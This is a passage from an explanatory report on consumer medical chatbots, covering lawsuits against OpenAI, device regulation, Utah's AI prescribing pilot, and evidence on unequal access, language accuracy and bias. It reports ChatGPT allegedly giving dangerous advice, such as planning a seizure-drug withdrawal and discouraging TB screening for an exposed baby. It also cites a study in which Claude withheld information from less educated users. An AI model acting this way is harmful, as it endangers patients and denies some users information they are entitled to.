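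Winters cites a second California law, which forbids AI systems from implying that their advice comes from a licensed professional. His lawyers say it took effect around 1 January 2026, more than five months after his embolism, so he may struggle to apply it to his case. Unusually, his privacy claim alleges that ChatGPT interfered with his ability to think and decide for himself, rather than that OpenAI leaked his records.

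OpenAI says ChatGPT is not meant to replace medical professionals, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026). A spokesman called the Wan case "incredibly heartbreaking" and said she had used an older version that is no longer available. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 and says newer models are better at recognising emergencies. Any improvement may matter to today's patients, but it doesn't settle whether the company was responsible for what the older model told Wan.

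No court appears to have ruled on these claims in either case by early December 2026. Colliander reports that the Wan case has joined San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a proceeding that groups earlier lawsuits against OpenAI. According to Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*, the cases concern GPT-4o and raise common questions of law and fact. Winters filed his lawsuit in the same court.

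Other families are making similar claims. In May 2026 the parents of Samuel Nelson, a college student, alleged that ChatGPT had recommended combining Xanax and kratom, a plant-based drug, on the day he overdosed, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026). In *AI in Health Care*, the law firm ArentFox Schiff advises healthcare organisations and AI developers to review their safeguards before the courts settle the law on such claims.

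The remedies Winters seeks could affect patients who never sue. He wants the court to make ChatGPT refuse all questions about diagnosis and treatment, and to suspend OpenAI's consumer health products until independent auditors find them safe. Such a refusal might have prevented the advice he describes, but it would also keep ChatGPT from telling a patient which diseases could explain years of pain. He also wants ChatGPT to end a conversation when someone needs immediate medical help, which would be safe only if it first told the person to call an ambulance.

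The EU's revised Product Liability Directive may soon make it easier for European patients to bring product claims. It explicitly covers software and is due to apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It also lets courts presume a defect or a causal link in some cases that are too technically complex for the injured person to prove.

### General information or a medical device

Regulators could prevent some of these harms by requiring evidence of safety before a product reaches patients. In the United States, software can count as a medical device if its maker intends people to use it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Regulators can infer that intention from the product's advertising and design as well as from the maker's disclaimers. US law exempts some software that advises doctors, provided the doctors can check the basis for its recommendations, but this exemption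 doesn't cover software that advises patients.

A general chatbot answers both requests for general information, such as "What does potassium do in the body?", and requests for a judgement about one person's care, such as "My potassium is 6.1 and I take heart tablets. Do I need to go to hospital?" Regulators, however, classify the product as a whole, not each reply. OpenAI's disclaimer for ChatGPT Health supports treating it as an information service, but a feature that connects a patient's records and interprets them weighs against this.

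The EU also starts from the maker's intended purpose. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally falls into a risk class that requires an independent assessment before sale. The features described earlier, such as how directly a chatbot's replies guide treatment, can therefore determine whether anyone outside the company has to check it.

### Utah's draft bill and prescribing pilot

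When a hospital uses AI, a patient may not know whether to blame the developer, the doctor or the hospital for a mistake. A draft Utah bill dated 24 November 2026 would set out who can be legally responsible when AI errors harm patients. Tanatarova reports that this could include developers, doctors and hospitals, and that patients would have to be told when clinicians use certain AI systems.

If an AI system recommends ten times the right dose, the developer might be at fault for the error, the doctor for approving an obviously dangerous prescription, or the hospital for switching off a dose alert. More than one could share the blame. When a patient follows a consumer chatbot's advice at home, no doctor or hospital checks it first, so the developer is the main target of a lawsuit.

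Becker's Hospital Review reported in October 2026 that Utah has also approved a pilot that lets an AI system from the company Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The system can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the system's decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

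In the Wan case, by contrast, a general chatbot allegedly planned the withdrawal of a drug that controlled seizures, and no clinician reviewed the plan. The Utah pilot limits both the harm a mistake can do and how long it can go unnoticed, but 500 patients are too few to rule out uncommon errors. If doctors found no serious mistakes among them, the true rate could still be as high as about six in 1,000 (the upper 95% confidence limit). That rate may be acceptable for acne creams, but a system that adjusted epilepsy medicine would need much stronger evidence.

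## Judging whether chatbots narrow or widen gaps in access to care

The lawsuits against OpenAI concern harm to individual patients, but chatbots can also change how healthcare is shared between groups. An access gap is a difference in how well groups can get the care they need. Even a mediocre chatbot can narrow this gap if it mostly helps people who have no care, but a safe and accurate one can widen it if most of the people it helps already have good care.

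The effect of chatbots on gaps in access to care depends on how many people in each group use them, how good the answers are for them, whether they can act on the answers and what the chatbot replaces. Looking at only one of these can mislead. For example, the gap may narrow even if fewer poor people than rich people use chatbots, because a good answer may help someone without a doctor far more than someone who has a doctor.

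### Who uses chatbots for health

Estimates of how many US adults use chatbots for health vary, mainly because researchers ask different questions. The table compares the Pew survey by Kikuchi and colleagues with a winter poll by the health-policy organisation KFF (2026), a second poll by KFF (2026) in May, and a survey by West Health (2026) and the polling company Gallup.

| Survey | Date | What counted as use | Share of adults |
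|---|---|---|---|
| Kikuchi and colleagues | June 2026 | Ever, for any of eight health reasons | 34% |
| KFF | February–March 2026 | In the past year, for physical or mental health | 32% |
| KFF | May 2026 | At least once a month | 29% |
| West Health | October–December 2025 | In the past 30 days | 25% |

YouGov's lower figure, 8%, is the share of people who turn to AI *first* for health information. The other figures are fairly consistent, except that if 32% of adults used AI in the past year and 29% use it monthly, about nine in ten users would be monthly users, which seems high. Growth in use may explain some of this, since KFF's monthly figure was only 17% in June 2024. Each KFF figure also has a margin of error of three percentage points.

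The survey results on income seem to conflict. In June results from Pew Research Center (2026), 48% of upper-income adults use chatbots for health, compared with 33% of middle-income and 28% of lower-income adults. The share is 44% among college graduates and 23% among people with a high school education or less. But KFF found in its May poll that about three in ten people across income and education groups used chatbots for health monthly, although it wrote in its summary that use was more common among people with higher incomes or more education.

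Both results can be right if many better-off adults use chatbots only now and then. If 48% of them have ever used one and about 30% use one every month, about 18% are occasional users. Among lower-income adults, the shares who have ever used one and who use one every month are almost the same, so few are occasional users. But the polls define income groups differently, and KFF reached a fifth of its respondents through prepaid mobile numbers, so it may have found poorer people whom Pew missed. Better-off adults are clearly more likely to have tried chatbots for health, but they may not be more likely to use them regularly.

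Pew Research Center reports that 56% of Asian, 39% of Hispanic, 35% of Black and 29% of white adults use chatbots for health. Only 17% of people aged 65 and over do, although older people generally need the most care.

Insured and uninsured adults differ mainly in their use of AI for mental health advice. In its winter poll, KFF found that 30% of uninsured adults had used AI for this purpose, compared with 14% of insured adults, but it found no such difference for physical health. Texas 2036's *AI is reshaping how some Americans get health information* combines the two kinds of use and reports 40% for uninsured adults and 31% for insured adults. Uninsured adults tend to be younger, which could account for some of the difference.

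Families affected by rare diseases are more likely than others to use AI for medical information. Fox commissioned the research company SSRS to survey 2,012 adults in early 2025. In the previous year, 38% of those in households with a rare disease had used AI to learn about a condition or treatment, compared with 21% of other adults. Another 7% of adults lived in a household where someone had an illness that doctors couldn't diagnose. Such households were about equally common at all levels of income and education.

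All these surveys provide little information about people who speak neither English nor Spanish. Fox's interviewers used only English, and Pew's figure for Asian adults represents only English speakers. These results don't show how many people use a chatbot for lack of a nearby clinician who speaks their language.

### How accuracy varies by language

*HealMed* (2026) provides the most direct comparison of languages, using a set of 1,000 medical test items in nine languages. Two bilingual medical experts checked every translation, so a low score is less likely to reflect a badly translated question. The researchers tested 14 models on the multiple-choice items and on items that require judging whether one medical statement follows from another.

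| Language | Average accuracy compared with English, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| German, Spanish, Portuguese | 2.1 to 3.8 lower |
| Japanese, Chinese, Thai | 5.9 to 6.5 lower |
| Swahili | 15.4 lower |
| Zulu | 28.9 lower |

The losses depend heavily on the model. Five commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, averaged 79–84% across Thai, Swahili and Zulu, at most 5.5 points below their results in the six other languages. No open or specialised medical model exceeded 60% in those three languages. A clinic that runs an open model to save money or protect patients' data could therefore give Zulu speakers much worse answers than a leading commercial chatbot would.

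The same pattern appeared when ten models answered questions in their own words. GPT-5.4 scored as well in the three languages with less digital text as in the others. But across all ten models, 59.7% of Zulu answers scored below 3 out of 5, compared with 10.3% of English answers. Many Zulu answers used the wrong medical terms, and nearly a third were partly or wholly in another language. An LLM whose own Zulu may be imperfect assigned these scores.

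Developers can reduce the gap between languages. *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026) describes models trained on medical text in many languages. They performed nearly 40% better on average than the original models. *Effects of Cross-lingual Evidence in Multilingual Medical Question Answering* (2026) tested a cheaper method, web search. For languages with little digital text, models did best with evidence in both English and the patient's language. A bilingual patient can ask a chatbot to search in both languages.

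HealMed's questions use professional medical language, so the results may not apply to someone who writes in a regional dialect or mixes two languages in a sentence. Test scores also can't show whether patients get better care. *Artificial intelligence and digital health equity*, a review of the evidence, found almost no studies of what happens to patients when LLMs handle communication in several languages.

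### How wording changes the answer

Two people can ask the same question in the same language and get answers of different quality. In *MIRA*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) wrote many versions of 60 low-risk medical questions in English and Chinese. Some versions used accurate medical terms and a clear structure, as a person with high health literacy might. Others asked for the same information in vaguer, less technical words.

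All five models nearly always answered, and two medically trained reviewers found no factual errors in 230 sampled answers. But answers to the vaguer questions had fewer concrete next steps and were slightly less complete, by 0.117 points on a five-point scale of missing information. The choice of model mattered far more, with a difference of 0.79 points between the best and worst. Slang or a casual style made almost no difference to completeness, and questions in Chinese received slightly fuller answers than questions in English.

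An earlier paper, *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024), found that the models it tested did worse for users with less education or weaker English, and worst for people with both. Claude also withheld information from less educated users more often. Xu and colleagues found almost no withholding in newer models, though they tested only low-risk questions.

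Xu and colleagues also told the models to adapt their language to the user without dropping medical content. Missing information fell by about 8% for Claude and 6% for Qwen but rose slightly for DeepSeek. A patient could try a similar instruction, such as "Use simple words, but keep every number, time limit and warning sign."

Tone can change triage advice too. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked ten physicians and five LLMs whether patients could look after themselves, should see a clinician or needed a test or referral. GPT-4o was right 91.7% of the time on the original cases, slightly more often than the physicians. When the researchers rewrote the cases in more emotional or colloquial language, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points.

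Some rewrites may have accidentally changed the medical facts, so the researchers repeated the analysis using only cases in which most physicians gave the same answer before and after rewriting. On these cases, across all the changes to tone and gender, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 3.6 points and a smaller Qwen model's by 13.0, while the physicians' accuracy barely changed. All five models are now old, but developers still have reason to test newer ones with the language of frightened or angry patients, who may already struggle to get a doctor to take them seriously.

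### Race, sex and income

Researchers can test for bias by giving a model the same case many times and changing only the description of the patient. *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology* reports 136,000 answers from ten LLMs to cases of digestive illness. The models were more likely to recommend a mental health assessment when the patient had a low income (odds ratio 1.49) or no job (1.48). The odds ratio was 1.63 for homeless Black patients and similar for homeless patients of other races.

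An assessment might help someone under severe financial strain, but it might also delay a bowel investigation if a doctor decides that the symptoms are psychological. These cases resemble questions a doctor would ask an LLM, so they don't show how often a chatbot responds differently to poorer patients who write about themselves.

*Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care by Chinese large language models* found that the answers of three Chinese LLMs differed by patients' sex, ethnicity, income and insurance, and less by their education. Qwen, for instance, estimated that women needed less pain medication than men. The studies of headache and of ChatGPT Health gave mixed evidence on whether chatbots give women less safe triage advice.

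Accuracy with real users may vary less. In the Fitbit study, Breda and colleagues found that SymptomAI's suggested diagnoses were slightly more accurate for people who were confident about finding health information online. Confidence in understanding medical information made no difference. However, participants rated their own skills, and because they all used a fitness app, the study probably included few of the people who struggle most.

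### Real conversations in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan

Most of this evidence comes from invented patients, but Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) studied real ones in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice*. They paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their ChatGPT histories, which contained 15,555 conversations about health. They had an LLM, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rate the safety of each reply from 1 to 7, and called a conversation high-risk if any reply scored 3 or less.

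By this measure, 20.6% of health conversations were high-risk in Nigeria, 21.5% in India, 22.3% in Brazil and 26.3% in Pakistan. The rate was higher for questions about symptoms and existing conditions (33–48%) than for general health information (8–12%). It was similar for men and women in three of the countries, but in Nigeria it was 27.7% for women and 10.0% for men.

One researcher read 128 of the high-risk conversations to find out what had gone wrong. In 56 of them, ChatGPT failed to refer the user to a professional or played down how serious or urgent the problem was. In one case, it advised a parent against tuberculosis screening for a baby who had been exposed to the disease.

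Some advice was unsafe only because of the user's own health. Fasting, for example, is harmless for most healthy adults but can be dangerous for someone with an ulcer. The researchers had Gemini rate 5,657 conversations again, adding health details that the same users had mentioned in earlier chats. About a quarter of the conversations that had seemed safe were now rated high-risk, and the ratings changed most for fitness advice.

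The share of high-risk conversations rose with each main version from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries, then fell with GPT-5.2 in India and Nigeria. The way the researchers scored conversations may explain part of the rise. If each reply has a 3% chance of being high-risk, a conversation with ten replies has a 26% chance of being high-risk (1 − 0.97¹⁰). The share would therefore rise if conversations with newer models were longer, even if no single reply became less safe.

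The study has no comparison group from richer countries, so it can't show whether people in these four countries get worse answers than Americans or Germans do. The participants were online workers, who are probably more comfortable with technology than most people in their countries. The study used Gemini to rate risk, so it doesn't show how many users were harmed.

### Trials in China and Kenya

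A few randomised trials have tested LLMs in health systems with too few doctors. *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care* reports a trial with 2,113 people in urban and rural parts of 11 Chinese provinces. Half used a chatbot with online lessons before a consultation, and half went straight to the consultation. The chatbot group scored 2.95 on a test of health awareness, and the other group scored 2.34. The trial suggests that this preparation teaches people something, but its main result was about knowledge rather than better health.

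*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial of 9,691 patients at 16 clinics in Kenya, in which clinicians rather than patients were given an LLM. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the LLM and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment, the odds of failure were lower with the LLM (odds ratio 0.77), but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08, so the difference could be due to chance. The researchers found no sign that the LLM caused harm.

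The safety result from Kenya doesn't carry over to patients who use a chatbot alone, because the Kenyan patients had a clinician who could ignore bad advice. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella cite a 2024 study in which simulated patients described diseases common in poorer countries. ChatGPT suggested unnecessary or harmful medicines in 23 of 27 trials, including 16 in which its diagnosis was right.

### Free and paid models

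If the best answers cost money, poorer patients will get worse ones. The evidence on this is limited and mixed. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026) found that expensive models did no better than free ones on questions about 48 medical topics, but the test was small. In *Artificial Intelligence Chatbots and Their Responses to Most Searched Spanish Cancer Questions*, Cheng, Anampa and colleagues judged both free and paid chatbots' answers to be of good quality, but hard to read and often unclear about what to do next.

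By contrast, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found more high-risk conversations with "mini" models than with the full-sized versions. Companies often use smaller models, which are cheaper to run, for free accounts. People may ask different models different questions, so this comparison is weaker than a test in which every model gets the same question.

### Acting on an answer

Good advice helps only if the patient accepts and can follow it. In *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026), a study in urban India, people with more and less education differed in which chatbot advice they considered legitimate. Several participants saw little value in a consultation that ended without a prescription. For a child with a cold, the right advice may be rest and fluids, but a parent who expects medicine may buy unnecessary antibiotics.

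For rare diseases, equally good chatbot answers can still lead to unequal rates of diagnosis, because patients also need other people's help. Suppose a chatbot correctly suggests a rare disease to 20 well-off people and 20 poorer people. To get a diagnosis, each person needs a referral to a specialist, then a genetic test, then insurance cover or money to pay for it. If each step succeeds 90% of the time for the well-off group, about 15 of the 20 get a diagnosis (20 × 0.9³). If each step succeeds 60% of the time for the poorer group, only about four do (20 × 0.6³).

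A diagnosis doesn't always lead to treatment either. Blease and colleagues cite figures showing that fewer than 10% of rare diseases have a treatment that changes the course of the illness. A diagnosis can still benefit a family, because it ends the search and may help them plan future pregnancies or join a clinical trial.

Chatbots can help with some of these steps. In Blease and colleagues' survey, more people had used AI to explore treatments or trials than to suggest a diagnosis. A chatbot can turn a trial's entry criteria into a checklist and list the nearest centres, though the patient should confirm with the trial team that the trial is still recruiting. This could matter most to families whose doctor knows nobody in the field. But some patients still can't afford to travel to a distant hospital, and many trials exclude people who don't speak English.

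Insurance appeals may be a better opportunity to narrow gaps. A patient whose insurer refuses to pay for a genetic test can ask a chatbot to compare the reasons for refusal with the policy and draft a reply. People who write well or can pay for advice can already do this. The patient or doctor needs to check every medical claim and reference in the letter, because a fabricated study could give the insurer another reason to refuse. None of these studies measured how often such appeals succeed, and appeals don't help people without insurance.

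### What a chatbot replaces

Surveys of people's reasons give some idea of what they would have done without a chatbot. In its winter poll, KFF asked people who had used AI for health in the past year for their major reasons:

| Major reason | All users | Users with household income under $40,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Could not afford to see a provider | 19% | 32% |
| Had no regular provider or could not get an appointment | 18% | 25% |

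Of all users, 65% said a major reason they used chatbots was to get quick answers. Among users under 30, 38% had no regular provider or could not get an appointment. In the survey by West Health and Gallup, about three in ten recent users did not want to pay for a doctor's visit, according to *Why so many Americans are using AI for health guidance* (Swenson and Sanders, 2026).

About 9% of lower-income adults may have turned to a chatbot largely because they couldn't afford a clinician. This estimate comes from multiplying KFF's 32% by Pew's 28% for use among lower-income adults. It is rough because the two surveys define low income differently and KFF interviewed only 458 AI users across all income levels.

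Lack of time can have the same effect as lack of money. Swenson and Sanders interviewed Rakesia Wilson, an assistant principal in Alabama who sometimes works 70 hours a week. Wilson uses chatbots to decide whether a problem justifies taking time off for an appointment. A correct answer can spare Wilson an unnecessary day off, but a wrong one may replace a visit that Wilson needed, even though a doctor was available.

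KFF found that 58% of people who had asked AI about physical health later followed up with a doctor or other provider, as did 42% of those who had asked about mental health. About 12% of all adults therefore used AI for a physical health question and did not follow up.

The 12% is not a count of missed visits, because someone who asked how much vitamin D is in milk had no reason to see a doctor, and someone with a cold may have recovered. The 58% doesn't show that chatbots send people to clinics either, since some already had an appointment. To measure how often chatbots replace doctor visits, researchers need to know who needed care and what each person would have done without the chatbot.

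Without chatbots, many people would have used a search engine or social media. KFF found that 40% of adults with incomes of $40,000 or less used social media for health information at least monthly. A chatbot may well be better than strangers' advice, but it isn't necessarily better than every free source. In the Oxford trial, people who used their usual sources, often the NHS website, were more likely to name a relevant condition than people who used chatbots.

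### An example with 100 people in each group

An invented example shows how use, benefit and replacement of care combine. Suppose 40 of 100 well-off people use a chatbot alongside their usual care, and each gains one point of benefit, perhaps from a better-prepared appointment. Of 100 poorer people, 30 use it. Twenty of them have no other care and gain two points each. The other ten could see a clinician, but they skip a visit they need because they rely on the chatbot, and they lose three points each.

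| Group | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Well-off people | 40 × 1 | +40 |
| Poorer people, if ten skip a visit | (20 × 2) − (10 × 3) | +10 |
| Poorer people, if those ten keep the visit and gain one point each | (20 × 2) + (10 × 1) | +50 |

The gap widens by 30 points if the ten people skip their visits and narrows by 10 points if they keep them. The chatbot, its answers and the number of users are the same in both cases.

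Each skipped visit lowers the poorer group's total by four points, because the person loses three points instead of gaining one. The gap narrows if no more than two of the ten people skip a visit and widens if three or more do. If everyone keeps their visits but worse answers reduce the gain for the 20 people without other care from 2 points to 1.5, the gap stays the same.

Poorer people can be better off overall even when the gap widens. In the first case, they gain ten points as a group. Someone who cares most about the total benefit might welcome that result, while someone who cares about equality might not. Either way, ten people have lost something they needed, and their loss may not show up in an average.

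The numbers of users in this example are broadly realistic, but the points are guesses. A trial could replace these guesses with evidence by offering a chatbot to randomly chosen people in richer and poorer areas, then comparing visits, delayed diagnoses and health in each. It would need to run long enough to include illnesses that get worse slowly.

### Help where there was none

Supporters of medical chatbots can argue that comparing them with doctors is unfair to people who can't see a doctor. A woman with no insurance and a painful, swollen leg may have to choose between a chatbot, a search engine and waiting. If the chatbot recognises a possible blood clot and tells her to go to hospital, it may save her life. Chatbots also cost patients little or nothing and are available at any hour, and the best models can now answer in Zulu almost as well as in English.

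On this view, waiting for perfect chatbots leaves people with no help at all in the meantime. The most disadvantaged people may also gain the most. In the discharge-summary trial, simpler wording most helped people with little health knowledge.

A chatbot's wrong answer can be worse than no answer if it leads someone to stay away from hospital, and people without a doctor have nobody to correct it. The case that chatbots narrow gaps in access is therefore strongest for tasks such as explaining a letter or finding a free clinic, and weaker for deciding whether chest pain can wait.

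### A lesser service for the poor

Critics fear that poor patients will get only a chatbot, while well-off patients will also see a doctor who can examine them, order tests and take responsibility for mistakes. Governments and insurers may feel less pressure to pay for clinics because they can point to chatbots as a cheap alternative. Clinics could then close or cut their hours, which would also harm people who never use a chatbot.

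Many patients would not choose to have AI as part of their care. In a January 2026 poll that SSRS conducted for Ohio State University's medical centre, 42% of Americans were open to it, down from 52% in 2024.

However, taking chatbots away would not give poor patients a doctor. None of these studies examined whether funders have cut services because chatbots exist, so the argument is mainly a warning about what governments and insurers might do. In response, they could treat chatbots as an addition to clinics, as in the Kenyan trial, and keep counting how many people can see a clinician.

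### A symptom of failing access

A third group sees heavy chatbot use as evidence that health systems are failing. GMJ News' *Why Patients Turn to AI Chatbots for Health Advice* (2026) describes a commentary in *Annals of Internal Medicine* that makes this argument. The physician Robert Shpiner told Patient Care Online (2026) that the attraction is "not that the tool is wise but that it is available". In Khaleej Times' *Frustrated by the medical system, patients turn to AI*, Robert Wachter of the University of California, San Francisco, points to months-long waits for specialists and visits that cost hundreds of dollars. Columbia University's *Paging ‘Dr. ChatGPT’* mentions waiting lists of more than a year in some specialties. According to research that TechTarget cites, nearly half of working-age US adults struggled to afford healthcare in 2025.

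Better chatbots may not narrow the gap in diagnoses if the gap comes from unequal access to care. In the rare-disease example, raising the number of correct suggestions from 20 to 40 in each group would increase diagnoses from about 15 to 29 among well-off people and from four to nine among poorer people, which would double the gap. The gap would close completely, with no improvement in the chatbot, if poorer people could get referrals, tests and insurance as easily as well-off people.

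Better access would not end the demand for chatbots, though, because many people with a good doctor would still ask a chatbot first. In KFF's winter poll, users gave quick answers as a major reason more than three times as often as they said they couldn't afford a provider, and 36% felt more comfortable looking up health questions in private.
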